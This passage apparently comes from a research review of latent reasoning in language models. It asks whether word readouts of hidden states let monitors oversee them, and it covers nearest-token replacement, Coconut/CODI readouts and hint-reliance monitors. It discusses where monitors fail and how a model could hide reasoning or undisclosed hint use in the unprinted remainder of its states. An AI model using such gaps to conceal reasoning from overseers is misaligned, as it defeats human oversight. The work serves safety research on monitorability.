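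The readability score is the cosine similarity between each state and its nearest token, averaged over the steps in a run. It is 1 if every state points in the same direction as some token. For comparison, the researchers apply the same measure to 2,000 random vectors.

The context-specificity score measures whether the printed words fit the question. It uses the Jaccard overlap between two sets of words, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two sets. The score is the overlap between the printed words and the run's own question, divided by the average overlap with other questions from the same benchmark. A score above 1 counts as specific to the question. For example, if the printout has four content words and the question has six, with three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If the average overlap with other questions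 is 0.05, the score is about 8.6.

Zou and colleagues report that the final models score well on both measures, but neither measures understanding. A string of randomly chosen words would get a perfect readability score, because each state would match a word exactly. Copying words from the question would give high context specificity without any reasoning. Context specificity also ignores words of one or two characters, so it can't be calculated for a printout of "30 + 40 = 70". Beating random vectors is fairly easy too, since embeddings cluster in a few broad directions and a state need only point the same way.

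In one example from the paper, the model must name the profession of the person who discovered how the colour of light depends on temperature. Part of the latent printout reads "there's a specific in in physics or to the color of light". A reader can follow the topic, but the noun after "specific", which would have identified the law, is missing. Gaps like this may occur because a blend of several candidate words can lie nearest to an uninformative token. If so, the printout is least reliable where the model is choosing between ideas.

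### Replacing each state with its nearest word

Zou and colleagues then tested what is lost by reading the states as printed words. During latent reasoning on MATH500, they replaced every state with the embedding of its nearest token, scaled to the length of the original vector, and compared this with several other changes. In the table, strength is the size of the change relative to the size of the original vector.

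| Change to the latent states | Strength | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Nearest token | 0.2 | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Random noise, half the vector's length | 0.5 | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| Same states in shuffled order | 0.8 | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Average of all latent states | 1.0 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| States from another problem | 1.4 | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Random tokens | 1.6 | 41.2% | 44.6% |

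The bottom rows show that the model uses its latent states. Its accuracy nearly halves when it is given states from another problem, so the states do more than give it extra time to compute. The random tokens also show the flaw in the readability score, since they would score a perfect 1 while ruining the reasoning.

Nearest-token replacement lowers the score by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one, or ten and five problems out of 500. Scores on the maths benchmarks varied by about 3 points between runs on average, so the true drop could be zero. If the average latent state is treated as having no specific content, the nearest tokens preserve 94% of the real states' benefit in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one.

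A strength of 0.2 between two vectors of equal length corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so the states were very close to words. Even the small loss may come from disturbing the input rather than from losing information. Random noise of strength 0.2 would help separate these explanations, but the weakest noise in the table has strength 0.5.

This is stronger evidence about the unprinted remainder than the tests on pretrained models, because HybridAgent could produce any vector and was trained with reinforcement learning. An operator could also make the replacement permanent. The printed words would then be a complete record of the latent inputs except for one number per step, the vector's length, which the replacement preserves. With the replacement, the models scored 82.6% and 87.2%, almost the same as text-only agents of the same sizes after comparable training (82.0% and 87.4%).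 On this benchmark, then, removing the remainder lowers the score by about as much as HybridAgent's whole advantage over text, and both amounts are small.

Blocking latent mode altogether lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% in the smaller model and 78.8% in the larger one. These runs had no latent states to lose information from, but the models had to write out steps they had been trained to leave in latent mode. The comparison therefore mostly measures how dependent the models had become on switching modes.

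Accuracy on one maths benchmark can change little even when many individual answers change. A net drop of ten correct answers, for example, could come from losing 40 and gaining 30. Counting how often the answer stays the same when words replace the states would better test whether the printed words predict behaviour. Rare effects are even harder to detect. If the invoice model skipped the bank check for one supplier because of the remainder, replacing states with words would stop it from doing so, but its average score on thousands of invoices would barely change.

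Maths problems also give a model no reason to hide anything, and the training data reserved latent mode for routine steps. Reinforcement learning later moved more of the reasoning into latent mode, but it ran for only 200 training steps on maths. A longer run, or a reward that conflicted with what overseers wanted, could lead the model to make more use of the 11-degree angle between a state and its word.

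### What vocabulary readouts recover from Coconut and CODI

Coconut has no training target that keeps its hidden states near word embeddings. When Zou and colleagues removed HybridLink and fed back hidden states directly, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% on MATH500 instead of 88.2%. CODI, another latent reasoning method, passes each hidden state through a small network, but the network's outputs don't have to resemble words. CODI trains the network to help the model reach the answer and to match, at one key position, the hidden state the model has when it reasons in text.

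In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between questions, much as Zou and colleagues later did. They tested four models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training them to reason both in text and with five Coconut states. The table shows the models' accuracy with their own reasoning and with reasoning from another question.

| Model | Text, own | Text, swapped | Coconut, own | Coconut, swapped |
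|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapping the text ruined many answers. Swapping the Coconut states changed between 8% and 23% of answers, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy barely moved. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the states are placeholders. That conclusion may be too general, because the models had learned latent reasoning from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles unlike MMLU. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut models can solve PrOntoQA without any latent steps, so training on it put little pressure on the models to store useful content in those steps.

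School arithmetic is a better test because models do need their latent steps there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on such problems, except for one CODI version, for which they used an existing model. They then listed the ten tokens the output layer favoured most at each latent step. Their software worked backwards from the final answer through a written solution, checking that each number appeared in these lists and that the inputs to each calculation appeared before its result.

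For Coconut with GPT-2, a complete solution turned up in 65% of correctly answered problems. The figure rose to 93% under a looser rule that lets numbers in the question serve as inputs without appearing in the lists. In the example about crosswords and sudokus, this rule requires only 30, 40 and 70 to appear, since the question supplies the rest. For the other three models, the figure was 8% to 17% under the strict rule and 65% to 71% under the looser one. Their readouts therefore contain the intermediate results but usually not the calculations that produced them. Chance doesn't explain the matches, because solutions to unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, even though the software tried five for each problem.

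An overseer usually has no written solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that guesses which calculation could have produced the leading number at each step and tests the guess. If the guess is 3 × 10 = 30, the method changes the 3 in the question to another number, such as 4, and checks whether the leading number becomes 40. They used 460 problems in which every number was different and fitted in one token. For Coconut with GPT-2, they found a full chain of calculations for 93% of correct answers when each calculation had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three.

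Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that passing these tests shows that a printed number tracks the calculation, but not that later steps use it. They also note that both methods learn from written solutions, which may be why the states resemble those solutions. They add that a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be harder to read.

The second method found a full chain much less often when a model was wrong than when it was right, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for Coconut with GPT-2. Overseers would most like to see the reasoning when a model is wrong. A missing chain could still be a warning that the answer is unreliable, even if it doesn't reveal the mistake.

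### Whether the readouts help an overseer

Zou and colleagues tested whether a monitor could oversee HybridAgent with the latent steps hidden. The monitor, a separate language model (GPT-4o-mini), read only the visible text and tool calls and predicted whether the final answer was correct. They measured its predictions with AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor scored 0.84 for the smaller HybridAgent and 0.77 for a text-only agent of the same size. The visible text was informative partly because the training data had kept the key decisions there. But a model has no reason to hide an honest mistake, so the result is weak evidence about whether the monitor would detect misconduct.

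*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested monitors on behaviour that a model may not mention. Each question came with a hint, such as a user's remark about what the answer might be, and monitors had to detect when the model relied on it. The model counted as relying on the hint only if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The hints were always correct, because a model rarely gives a wrong hinted answer by itself, and this would have made reliance too easy to detect.

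They compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned in text with versions trained with CODI and SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT extends CODI with a decoder trained to turn each latent state back into a written step. Since some models ignored hints at first, they trained all of them to follow hints to varying degrees. Some monitors were language models trained to read the answer alone, the written reasoning or a logit-lens readout of the latent states. Others were probes, small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states as it writes the answer.

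The table gives average AUROC scores for text reasoning and CODI. The monitors were trained on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. SVAMP (arithmetic) and SIQA (social situations) supplied unfamiliar test questions. The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the reported differences.

| Model and what the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning: reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
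| Text reasoning: probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

On GSM8K, the logit-lens words closed most of the gap between CODI and written reasoning. They worked because hints leave a visible contradiction in the arithmetic. In the text-reasoning model, the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in only 4% of other cases. Much of the benefit disappeared on SVAMP, where the words raised the score by just 0.02 over reading the answer alone. The monitor may have learned patterns specific to GSM8K.

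On ECQA, the words didn't help at all. Common-sense reasoning can support several answers, so a model that follows a hint can write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, leaving no contradiction to detect. Giving the hint-reliant cases reasoning from unrelated questions raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82, which confirmed that the missing contradiction mattered. The CODI printouts for these questions were also mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was trained to write readable steps, produced more regular text, but it decoded every latent state as a variation on one uninformative phrase beginning with "People", so its output wasn't useful to a monitor.

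Probes were the most consistent monitors across tasks and types of reasoning, but they sometimes failed. The SIM-CoT probe scored only 0.53 on SIQA, close to guessing and worse than checking whether the answer matched the hint. Probes also need labelled examples of the behaviour and access to the model's hidden states, and they give a score without an explanation that a person could check.

Ferreira and colleagues tested only 1-billion-parameter models, and neither CODI nor SIM-CoT uses soft tokens. With a full log of soft tokens, a monitor would not have to guess at the reasoning through the logit lens. The log would probably help most on arithmetic, where a wrong number is easy to spot. It might help little on common-sense questions, because the monitor that scored 0.68 could already read the model's full reasoning as ordinary text.
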